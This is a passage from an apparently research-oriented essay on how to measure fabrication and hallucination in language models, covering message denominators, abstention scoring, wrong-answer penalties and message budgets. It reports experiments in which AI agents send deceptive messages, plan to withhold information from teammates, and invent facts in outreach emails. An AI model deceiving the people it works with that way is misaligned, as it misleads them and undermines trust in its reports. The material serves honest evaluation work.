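A similar reversal occurs within the mixed condition. The competitive agent's messages were deceptive 36.2% of the time, compared with 17.5% for one of its aligned teammates. But the competitive agent sent about 2.5 messages per trial, while the teammate sent 10. Over 500 agent-rounds each, that comes to roughly 42 deceptive messages from the competitive agent and 87 from the teammate. Someone who wanted fewer deceptive messages would pick the teammate if both agents had to write every round, and the competitive agent if both could choose when to write.

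### Why the published rates do not multiply exactly

Multiplying the speaking rate by the per-message rate should give the per-opportunity rate, but for the aligned agents 0.86 × 28.65% is 24.6%, not 23.25%. The main reason is that Shi leaves uncheckable messages out of the per-message denominator but includes them in the number of messages per agent-round. Many of these messages may be honest. For example, an accurate report that a region is empty counts as uncheckable if no event has occurred there.

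The identity works if both rates use the same messages. The aligned agents sent 1,493 public and 231 private messages, or 1,724 in total. Since 23.25% of 2,000 is 465, they sent 465 deceptive messages, which is 27.0% of the total:

0.862 × 0.270 = 0.2325

The same calculation gives 284 deceptive messages out of 1,480 for the mixed condition and 159 out of 830 for the competitive one, so both rates are 19.2% when the denominator is every message sent. The competitive agents' higher rate in the table therefore depends on which messages Shi excluded.

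That comparison is also fragile because it changes in an appendix to the thesis, which probably uses an earlier version of the labelling code. The per-message rates there are 32.44% for the aligned agents, 22.37% for the mixed group and 17.51% for the competitive agents. Message volumes are the same as in the main results, but here the competitive agents fabricate less per message than the mixed group. The aligned agents have the highest rate in every version, and the competitive agents always have the lowest rate per opportunity.

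Dividing by all messages also splits the 2.9-fold gap between the aligned and competitive agents into two factors. The aligned agents wrote 2.08 times as often, and each of their messages was 1.41 times as likely to be deceptive, so most of the gap reflects how much they wrote.

Shi attributes the competitive agents' lower rate of fabrications per message to withdrawal rather than honesty. But dividing by messages already removes the effect of sending fewer messages, so withdrawal can lower the rate only if the agents kept quiet when they would have been most likely to fabricate.

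### Fabrication by round, channel and position

The competitive agents seem to have written least when their messages were least reliable. The share of messages containing a fabrication rose in all three conditions between the first round and the last, from 15.3% to 31.8% for the aligned agents, from 5.0% to 35.7% for the mixed group and from 8.3% to 41.3% for the competitive agents. The competitive agents sent only 46 messages in the final round, compared with an average of 83 per round. Their overall per-message rate therefore gives more weight to the earlier, more truthful rounds.

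It isn't clear why fabrication increased. As the game goes on, the settlement's supplies shrink, events get worse and the end approaches, and Shi could not separate these causes.

Private messages were also deceptive more often than public ones in every condition. Among aligned agents, 40.3% of private messages and 24.9% of public messages were deceptive. Among competitive agents, the rates were 43.7% and 16.3%, though the 43.7% is imprecise because it rests on only 87 private messages. A model that writes mostly in public could therefore look more honest than one that writes mostly in private, even if the two behaved identically in each channel. Reporting a separate rate for each channel avoids this.

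An agent's starting position had a surprisingly large effect on its deception rate. In the aligned condition, where all four agents had the same model and goal, rates ranged from 18.4% for the agent that started in the forest to 38.7% for the one that started in the mines. Position probably explains much of the competitive agent's high rate in the mixed condition too, because it always started in the mines. A comparison of models in a setting like this should rotate them through the positions, or it may mistake effects of position for differences between models.

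The main results compare goals within a single model. They show that the denominator can change a conclusion, but not which models fabricate most. The appendix contains figures for other OpenAI models, but Shi leaves the comparison between models to future work because of revisions to the labelling code.

### What happened in the silent rounds

A per-opportunity rate counts every silent round as free of fabrication. To find out whether that was fair, Shi had a judge, also GPT-5.4, read each agent's private plan together with the labels on its messages. The judge called a round premeditated if the plan expressed an intention to deceive that matched what the agent then did. This included rounds in which the agent planned to withhold information and then sent nothing. If the agent sent a deceptive message that its plan gave no sign of, the judge called the round impulsive.

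| Condition | Impulsive rounds | Premeditated rounds | Total | Premeditated rounds with no deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned | 20.10% | 4.75% | 24.85% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 12.20% | 10.15% | 22.35% | 85.2% |
| All competitive | 6.15% | 24.65% | 30.80% | 92.9% |

In 61% to 93% of premeditated rounds, the agent sent no deceptive message and either stayed silent or sent something true but incomplete. If planned withholding counts against an agent, the competitive agents' record per opportunity goes from the best to the worst.

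There are good reasons to doubt that reversal. Shi describes the prompts as free of any reference to deception or strategy, but they included an instruction to consider what was in the agent's interest "to share or keep private" and a request for a plan covering what the agent would and wouldn't share. Agents given that request will naturally write down things they intend not to share. The judge then counted a plan to keep one's inventory private as premeditated omission, whether or not anyone else needed to know the inventory. In the appendix with the older figures, premeditation among the competitive agents is 42.35% instead of 24.65%, so the measure is sensitive to how it is applied.

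Most of the competitive agents' silence was not premeditated, even by this generous standard. They sent 830 messages in 2,000 agent-rounds, which leaves at least 1,170 with no message. The silence could have been premeditated in at most 458 of those (39%), and the judge found no plan to withhold anything in the rest.

### Counting only the relevant opportunities

Some opportunities to send a message give an agent little to lie about. An agent halfway through filling in a form could send an email, but it would have little reason to mention a payment, let alone invent one. If one model's work involves many such moments, its rate of fabrications per opportunity will be low for reasons unrelated to honesty.

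Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with a version of this problem in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a study of broken promises. They tested nine models on six games from economics. In each scenario, a model learns which actions it and the other players have publicly announced, then privately chooses what to do. Choosing an action other than the one it announced counts as a lie. The researchers sort lies by their consequences, assuming that the other players keep their word. The categories include win-win lies, which benefit the liar without harming the group, and selfish lies, which benefit the liar at the group's expense.

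Some games make certain lies impossible, so Shi and colleagues use an opportunity-conditioned rate:

rate for one kind of lie = lies of that kind / situations in which that kind was possible

Conditioning changes the rate in their three-player version of El Farol Bar, a game in which players choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them turn up. GPT-5 told win-win lies in 50% of situations. Such a lie was possible in only half of the situations, and GPT-5 told one every time, so its conditioned rate was 100%.

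The same correction separates zeros forced by a game's rules from zeros that depend on the model's behavior. No model told a win-win lie in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill, because the rules of that game don't allow one. Qwen3-235B also told none in the three-player Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody must bear a cost to spare the whole group a larger one, even though such a lie was possible in half of the situations. Only this second zero is evidence about the model, and it could reflect poor calculation rather than reluctance to lie.

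Across models and games, the conditioned rates averaged 72.9% for win-win lies and 38.4% for selfish ones, a difference that can't be seen in the overall lying rate of 56.6%. These rates count broken promises, which are not false statements of fact, so they are not fabrication rates. The researchers also assigned the announcements and instructed the models to maximise their payout, so a model that broke its announced promise was arguably just following instructions.

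Assigning the announcements made the models much easier to compare, because they all had the same opportunities to fabricate and none could improve its record by announcing less. But this test can't show what a model would choose to announce, or whether it would announce anything.

An evaluator of agents' emails could borrow the formula by measuring how often an agent invents a payment when it owes somebody money. This removes irrelevant moments from the denominator and makes agents with different tasks easier to compare. It doesn't solve the problem of silence, because when an agent owes money and writes to nobody, that moment still counts as one without a fabrication.

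### A rule for choosing

The best denominator is usually the quantity that will stay fixed when the model is deployed. A customer-service agent must answer every customer, so the number of messages is fixed and the per-message rate is best. If an agent writes a weekly report covering a set list of facts, the amount of information is fixed and the per-claim rate is better. The per-opportunity rate suits an agent that will be as free to stay silent as it was in the test. The share of runs containing a fabrication is appropriate when one fabrication would make the whole run unusable.

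The evaluator should choose among the four rates before seeing the results. One of them will often favour the model the evaluator prefers, and it is easy to find reasons afterwards for using that rate.

When a comparison isn't meant for a particular job, the per-message rate is a reasonable default, because a model can't lower it directly by staying silent. The speaking rate should always appear beside it, since readers need to multiply the two to get the per-opportunity rate. The speaking rate also indicates how selective the model was. A per-message rate of 5% is a fair guide to the next message from a model that wrote at nearly every opportunity. But if the model wrote at only one opportunity in twenty, it may have written only when it had something solid to report, and its rate could rise sharply if its job required it to write every time.

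If message lengths differ, the number of claims per message belongs in the same table. The raw counts belong there too, with uncheckable messages listed separately. Readers can work out that the mixed and competitive agents tied at 19.2% only because Shi gives the number of messages in each channel in an appendix.

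## Scoring single answers when a model may decline or answer briefly

Silence is easiest to handle when every model gets the same list of questions. All the models then have the same number of opportunities to speak, and a model can stay silent only by declining to answer. A wrong answer isn't always a fabrication, since a model may have learned something false in training, but the scoring problem is the same.

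### Three error rates

Suppose a model answers *c* questions correctly, answers *w* wrongly and declines *a*. Call a question a miss if the model did not get it right, whether it answered wrongly or declined. Testers commonly use three error rates:

errors per question = *w* / (*c* + *w* + *a*)

errors per attempt = *w* / (*c* + *w*)

errors per miss = *w* / (*w* + *a*)

Errors per question correspond to an agent's per-opportunity rate, and errors per attempt correspond to its per-message rate. Errors per miss have no counterpart in an agent's log, because nobody has a list of the messages the agent should have sent.

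The choice of rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose models X and Y each get 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Errors per question | Errors per attempt | Errors per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 11% | 50% |
| Y | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 50% | 25% |

X is right four times as often as Y and wrong half as often, so nearly everyone would rather use X. But X looks twice as bad when scored per miss, because it guessed on half of its 20 misses while Y guessed on a quarter of its 80.

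Errors per miss can rise when a model improves. If Y learned the answers to 40 of the questions it now declines, it would have 60 correct, 20 wrong and 20 declined. Its errors per miss would rise from 25% to 50%, even though it made no new mistakes.

The rate is still useful as an estimate of how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer. That matters to someone whose questions will be much harder than the test's, since the model will lack the answer more often.

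Test designers use the name "hallucination rate" for several of these quantities and for others. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, which would give X a rate of 20% and Y a rate of 80%. Readers need to know the formula behind each published rate before comparing two of them.

### AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, publishes errors per miss for its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions. The models work without search tools. Their instructions say that they should answer only if confident and that declining is better than answering wrongly. A model that guesses often on this test therefore does so despite being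 explicitly invited to decline.

Another language model then labels each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. Partially correct answers count in the denominator but not the numerator, so a model can lower its rate by answering vaguely as well as by declining.

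In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one 59% of the time. In late October it reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of all questions a model gets wrong also depends on how many it gets right. At Astra's rate, a model that got half of all questions right would get about 30% wrong, and one that got 80% right would get about 12% wrong.

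For some models one can work out the total, because Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Let *C* be the share correct, *H* the hallucination rate and *N* the net score as a fraction. The share of wrong answers is *H* × (1 − *C*), so *N* = *C* − *H* × (1 − *C*), and therefore

*C* = (*N* + *H*) / (1 + *H*)

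Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which works out to about 65% of questions answered correctly and 17% answered wrongly. Carbon had a net score of 54, with about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Carbon scored higher because it made far fewer errors, even though it gave fewer correct answers. Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate, was not in the top three by net score, so it scored at most 46 and answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

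A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In June 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that small knows few specialist facts, so it probably got that rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

Journalists sometimes mistake the hallucination rate for a share of all answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to 142% of answers. Wrong answers were actually about 40% of the total. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports nearly the same figures and correctly interprets the high rate as a sign of overconfidence.

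Rankings of real models can also reverse. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while Grok 4 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 64%. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and Grok 39%, so Haiku looks better on both measures. But of the answers that were either right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok's. (The gap narrows if partially correct answers count as attempts.) A user would therefore have had slightly more reason to trust an answer from Grok.

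The hallucination rate is easier to interpret alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra missed fewer questions and answered a smaller share of those incorrectly instead of declining, so its number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 44%. If accuracy had dropped, part of the improvement might have come from declining questions that the older model got right.

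A model can have high accuracy and still give many wrong answers. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model tested, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%. This rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering partially. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined or partially answered only 6%.

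### Penalties for wrong answers

Many tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that such tests are one reason models keep hallucinating, because developers try to improve their models' scores.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of its paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two percentage points, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer scored one point and each wrong answer lost a twentieth of a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would lead.

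Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and declining scores 0. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*)

points from giving it. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the threshold in each question's instructions. Otherwise a model that declines at 60% confidence may lose to one that answers, merely because it guessed the tester's preferences wrongly.

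Artificial Analysis' net score uses a penalty of 1. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, though even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. The company's overall index of model ability gives accuracy and hallucination different weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%, so a model that always declined would earn a third of the available marks for factual knowledge.

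The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answers will be used. Opus 5.5 answers about 7 percentage points more questions correctly than Carbon but also gets about 13 points more wrong, so the two tie when the penalty is about half the credit for a correct answer. Someone who checks every answer anyway might reasonably set a lower penalty and choose Opus. If the answers will be copied into a contract, the penalty should be far higher, which favors Carbon.

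### Comparing models that answer different shares of the questions

A score with a penalty still depends on the choice of *k*. Plotting each model's error against the share of questions it answers removes the need to choose *k*, at least when one model has lower error at every share.

To draw the curve, the tester gets a confidence score for each answer, either by asking the model or by computing the score from the model's output probabilities. The tester then sets a cutoff and treats every answer below it as declined. Raising the cutoff leaves fewer answers, and a smaller share of them should be wrong. Each cutoff gives one point on the curve, which plots errors per attempt (selective risk) against the share of questions answered (often called coverage).

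Suppose model P answers 90% of questions and gets 20% of those wrong, while model Q answers 50% and gets 10% of those wrong. These two points don't show which model is more reliable. But if P's confidence cutoff is raised until it answers only 50% of questions, and it then gets 6% of those wrong, P is better at that level of coverage. The two models will probably answer different questions there, but the comparison is fair because the curve partly measures how well a model's confidence picks out the questions it can answer.

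Two points are sometimes enough to rank two methods. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) kept a small open model, Qwen3-14B, fixed and compared ways of deciding which of its answers to release. The baseline used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, and the alternative used a separately trained selector. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered errors per attempt from 23.0% to 14.5%. Because the selector improved both, no penalty for errors could favour the baseline.

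Multiplying the two figures shows that wrong answers stayed at about 4.5% of all questions, while correct ones rose from 15.6% to 26.4%. The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, where it beat the baseline but scored below a system that always declines. This happens when a model's correct answers are too few to offset the penalty for its wrong ones, so a user would have been better off with no answers.

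Terven and colleagues note that selective risk is undefined for a model that never answers, just as an agent that sends no emails has no per-message rate. Points on the curve at very low coverage are also unreliable. If a model answers only three questions and gets all three right, its selective risk is based on almost no evidence.

Training can push a model towards that end of the curve so that it gives fewer correct answers, as happened in *KARL*. Measuring this loss requires separating needless declining from needed declining. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) counts a declined question as needless if the original model, before the intervention, had answered it correctly. It compares several interventions on the same model, two of which appear below. Self-consistency makes the model decline when several of its sampled answers disagree. VeriFY trains the model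 to check its first answer with a second question before deciding whether to respond.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Correct | Wrong | Needlessly declined | Other declined | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.5% | 40.5% | n/a | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| Self-consistency | 14.8% | 1.7% | 40.6% | 42.8% | 10.4% |
| VeriFY (one variant) | 50.0% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 28.0% | 21.5% |

Self-consistency has half of VeriFY's error rate per attempt, but it made the model decline about 73% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. VeriFY removed two thirds of the wrong answers while declining far fewer of those questions. A developer who compared only error rates per attempt would miss this difference. The two methods differed less on larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, self-consistency needlessly declined only 4.4% of questions.

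This method requires an original version of the same model, so it can't compare models from different companies. The developer Lech Mazur avoids this problem in his confabulation benchmark by choosing questions for which he knows whether declining is right. Each model reads a set of documents and then answers questions about them. The confabulation rate is the share of questions with no answer in the documents that the model answers anyway. The non-response rate is the share of questions with an answer in the documents that the model fails to answer. A model that always declined would have a confabulation rate of 0% but a non-response rate of 100%.

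Publishing refusal rates alongside hallucination rates only helps if people who report the results include both. Vectara, a company that tests how faithfully models summarise news articles, tracks refusals as well as hallucinations. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* mentions this, but it ranks the models by hallucination rates between 0.795% and 4.9% and gives no refusal rates.

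### Free and forced report

Psychologists who study human memory faced this problem decades earlier. A witness who volunteers only what they are sure of will be more accurate than one who must answer every question, even if both remember the same amount. In 1996 Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith contrasted free report, in which people may leave questions unanswered, with forced report, in which they must answer all of them. Under forced report, accuracy (the share of answers that are correct) equals the share of all questions answered correctly, but under free report the two can differ, because people can raise their accuracy by skipping questions they are unsure of.

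Koriat and Goldsmith first had participants answer every question in a general-knowledge test (forced report) and rate their confidence in each answer. The participants then went through the questions again and could skip any of them (free report), with payment for correct answers and a penalty for wrong ones. Those who faced a heavier penalty volunteered fewer answers, which were more accurate but included fewer correct ones in total. Because the participants had already answered every question, the researchers could see which answers they withheld.

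A tester can do the same with language models by asking each question in two separate sessions, one that allows declining and one that doesn't. Suppose two models each decline 40 of 100 questions when allowed to. When made to answer, one gets 5 of those 40 right and the other gets 30. The free-report scores alone wouldn't show that the first model declined mostly when it didn't know, while the second withheld many correct answers.

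Forced answers need careful labelling because a tester who forbids "I don't know" is partly responsible for the wrong guesses, so those guesses are better evidence of missing knowledge than of a tendency to fabricate. Some models will decline despite the instruction, and the tester should count those refusals instead of dropping the questions. Forcing an agent to send messages is harder than forcing it to answer a question, since no fixed question determines what each message should be about.

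### Why longer answers contain more errors

Two models that answer every question can still differ in how much they say. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested how length affects accuracy by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each biography into single facts and looked for support for each one on Wikipedia, then on Google if it found none there.

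The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. For 140 topics other than people, such as a virus, it fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Errors rose from 5.5% of facts to 9.5%, an increase of more than 70%. If the number of facts grew in proportion to the number of words, the longer biographies would contain almost nine times as many errors but just under five times as many correct facts. Comparing one model's 100-word answers with another's 500-word answers could therefore show a clear difference in error rates even if the models were equally reliable at any given length.

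Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first was that one error leads to others. They changed a detail in a biography's opening sentence, such as a date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. This lowered accuracy in the opening sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, but accuracy in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the planted error. In biographies without planted errors, an unsupported fact made the next fact slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect did not extend to later facts.

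Another possibility was that models become less accurate after they have already written a lot of text. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write a section of about 100 to 400 words on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. The career section's accuracy barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%. The result was similar when the first section covered the person's private life instead.

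The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the model wrote about two topics. For early life and career, for example, it was 88.3% instead of 86.0%. This supports the idea that GPT-4o states its most reliable facts first and doubtful ones later. It is also consistent with the high accuracy of opening sentences, which tend to contain a person's best-known details.

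The experiment's checker agreed with human labellers on only 89% of facts. Obscure facts are harder to find online even when they are true, so the checker may have wrongly rejected more of them in the long biographies, which would exaggerate the decline. The experiment also covers only one old model, and the size of the effect could well differ for current ones. But the explanation is plausible for any model that starts with what it knows best, so testers should check for a length effect.

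An agent that writes long emails may have the same problem. If it has three facts about a product and writes five paragraphs, it has to repeat itself, pad with generalities, or invent something.

### Equal words are not equal claims

Asking every model for the same number of words does not ensure that they make the same number of claims. Models can make very different numbers of claims in the same space, and even one model's number of claims per word changes with its instructions.

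Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had GPT-4 talk with people about conspiracy theories they believed. In one condition, they told it to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This roughly halved the words it wrote per conversation, from 1,226 to 588, but reduced its specific factual claims by only a third, from 26.2 to 17.7. Claims per 100 words therefore rose from 2.1 to 3.0. If a tester cut the ordinary version to 588 words, it would contain about 13 claims, assuming they are spread evenly, compared with about 18 in the concise version.

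Comparing errors per 100 words would therefore penalise concise writing. If 10% of the claims were false in both versions, the ordinary version would contain 0.21 false claims per 100 words and the concise one 0.30. Where length matters, it is better to match answers by their number of claims.

### Scoring at a fixed number of facts

Researchers who evaluate long answers have tried to include the number of facts in the score. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the share of an answer's facts that Wikipedia supports. To discourage very short answers, their software multiplies the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts by e^(1 − 10/*n*), where *n* is the number of facts. An answer with five facts keeps 37% of its score. The penalty ends at ten facts, so an answer with fifty facts scores no higher than one with ten if the same share is supported.

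In 2024 Wei and colleagues proposed F1@K, which rewards correct facts up to a chosen number *K*. If an answer contains *S* supported facts and *U* unsupported ones, then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *U*)

recall at *K* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wei and colleagues used *K* = 64, the median number of facts in the answers they collected, and *K* = 178, the maximum. The choice of *K* can decide which answer wins:

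| Answer | Facts right | Facts wrong | Precision | FActScore with penalty | F1@20 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 36 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The short answer scores highest on precision, the medium one on FActScore and F1@20, and the long one on F1@64. Before seeing any answers, the tester should therefore set *K* to roughly the number of facts a reader wants.

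Versions of these methods are still in use. VeriScore, a later measure that covers only checkable claims, uses F1@K. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when it scores HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 health conversations.

F1@K is a sensible measure of how useful an answer is but a poor measure of fabrication, because it combines false statements and missing facts in a single number. With *K* = 64, the short answer in the table scores 0.14 without containing any errors, and an answer with 10 correct facts and 64 false ones would get the same score. Someone who wants to know whether a model fabricates needs to see the precision and the number of claims separately.

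A more direct approach is to ask every model for the same number of facts, say ten about each person, and count the false ones. If every model complies, errors per claim and errors per answer rank them identically. One model may still state easy facts, such as a politician's nationality, while another gives the dates of minor appointments. Asking for specific facts prevents this, but it also hides which facts each model would otherwise have stated.

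### OpenAI's explanation for o3's errors

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. This was about twice the 16% rate of its predecessor, o1. OpenAI attributed the increase to o3 making more claims overall, which leads to more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

The published figures fit this description. o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly, and o3 59%. If the hallucination rates are also shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 attempted 63% and o3 attempted 92%. In OpenAI's figures for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, o3 also made about one more claim per response than GPT-4o.

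But answering more questions explains only part of the increase. o1 was wrong on 25% of its attempts. At that rate, o3 would have been wrong on about 23% of all questions, given how many it attempted, instead of 33%. So about 7 of the 17 additional percentage points came from answering more often, and the other 10 came from a higher error rate per attempt.

Those 10 points don't prove that o3 was less reliable on any given question. The questions o1 declined were probably harder than average, so any model that attempted them would have made more errors per attempt. A forced-report run of o1 on the same questions would have helped settle this. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so o1 was the better choice for anyone who considered a wrong answer more than about 0.7 times as bad as a correct one was good.

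## Giving every model the same message budget

A message budget is the number of messages that each model may send, must send, or will have counted. Agents that write to people and to each other have no fixed list of questions to answer, so an evaluator who wants equal exposure has to set this number.

No published study appears to compare how much different models fabricate when each has the same message budget. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) came closest. It tested 17 models on the same 270 impossible programming requests, such as one to use a software package that does not exist. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% of requests for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Each model had the same number of chances to hallucinate because it had to answer every request once, whereas an agent with an email account chooses when to write.

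Other experiments with budgets have measured task success, deception or rule-breaking, so they can show that a budget changes what models do, but not how much it changes fabrication.

An evaluator can equalise exposure in at least five ways:

| Procedure | Difference it removes | Difference it leaves | Distortion it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first *m* messages | Number of messages and their place in the sequence | When and why each model wrote | Ignores whatever a model did later |
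| Keep a random *m* messages | Number of messages | Place in the sequence, timing and reasons for writing | Compares one model's early messages with another's late ones |
| Cap messages during the test | The excess of talkative models | Quiet models still send fewer than the cap | Models may save up messages or put more into each |
| Require a message at every opportunity | Speaking rate | How much each message contains | Produces messages the model would not have sent |
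| Have every model continue the same frozen history | Everything that happened before the message | Length and choice of subject | Gives a model a past it might never have created |

### Cutting finished logs to the same size

Keeping the first *m* messages requires only a log. The evaluator fixes *m*, sorts each model's messages from a run by the order sent, and labels the first *m*. The comparison then covers the same message positions, first through *m*th, for every model.

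The messages can still cover different lengths of time, because a talkative agent may send seven emails in an afternoon while a quiet one takes two weeks. In Vending-Bench Arena, misaligned emails became rarer as the simulated year went on, so a talkative agent's first messages would come from the period when they were most common.

The evaluator can instead draw *m* messages at random from each log. On average, such a sample has the same fabrication rate as the whole log, so random sampling doesn't correct the per-message rate and only makes it less precise. It is still useful when one model has written too many messages to label them all.

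Random sampling also removes an unfair advantage that quiet models have when people ask whether a model fabricated at all. If a model sent *M* messages and fabricated in *F* of them, the chance that a random *m* include at least one fabrication is

1 − C(*M* − *F*, *m*) / C(*M*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A model that fabricated in 10 of 100 messages has a 53% chance of showing a fabrication in a random seven. That is the figure to set beside a model that sent only seven messages, since the full log of 100 is certain to show one.

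### Why the first seven and a random seven can disagree

Seven is the natural budget for comparing the AI Village's agents, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails each. Most of the Claude agents started inventing things only after 5 to 10 puzzle-game emails, so their first seven emails would contain few inventions and look almost as honest as Gemini's. Seven chosen at random would come mostly from later emails and look much less honest.

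Tekofsky gives no separate count for each Claude agent, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent sent 70 emails, and all but the first seven contained fabrications. Taking the first seven would yield no emails with fabrications, while taking seven at random would yield 6.3 on average.

Both results are correct. The first seven emails show how the agent behaves in a short campaign, and the random seven show what a typical email looks like in a long one. The first seven are fairer for a comparison with Gemini, because Gemini's emails were also the start of what might have been a longer campaign. A random seven could pair Gemini's third email with another agent's fiftieth.

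If the two methods agree, the model's fabrication rate probably doesn't depend much on how many messages it has already sent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fabricated things from its first email on, would probably score badly under both methods. A large gap between the methods is also a finding, and readers will miss it if the evaluator reports only one result.

Neither method adds evidence about quiet models. Cutting the Claude agents to seven emails discards much of the evidence about them, but it doesn't show what Gemini would have written in an eighth email. o3 sent no emails, so no budget above zero would work for every agent in the Village.

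In Vending-Bench Arena, the model that sent the fewest emails sent 21. Limiting every model to 21 would discard about 89% of the emails and leave that model's record unchanged. The evaluator should therefore report each model's full record beside the one limited to 21 emails.

### Using several budget sizes

A single budget can favour one model by accident, so it is better to repeat the comparison at several sizes, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 messages, and plot the results as a curve. The invented agent with 70 emails would have fabricated in none of its first 5, 30% of its first 10 and 65% of its first 20. Gemini's curve would stay at zero and end at seven emails, so readers could see where its data ends.

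These cumulative figures respond slowly to a change in behaviour. The same agent fabricated in every email from its 11th to its 20th, but the cumulative figure of 65% hides this. Plotting the rate for each block of messages as well makes the change visible.

As the budget grows, fewer runs contain enough messages to fill it, so at large budgets the curve may describe only runs in which a model sent unusually many messages. The evaluator should print the number of runs under each point. It also helps to draw a second curve using only the runs that reach the largest budget. If the two curves differ at small budgets, runs with many messages differ from runs with few in their early messages too.

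*Mind the Cap* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) shows how badly a single budget can mislead, although the study limited tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) rather than messages, and measured accuracy rather than fabrication. Goyal and Ray gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 250 maths problems in each of several languages. The model either reasoned in the language of the problem or translated the problem into English first.

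With a limit of 128 tokens, the model solved 8.7% of the Swahili problems by reasoning in Swahili and 0.6% by translating. By 256 tokens, translation was ahead. Reasoning in Swahili probably did better at the tight limits because its quickest answers arrived sooner. A tester who used only 128 tokens would have recommended the worse method for anyone with a higher limit.

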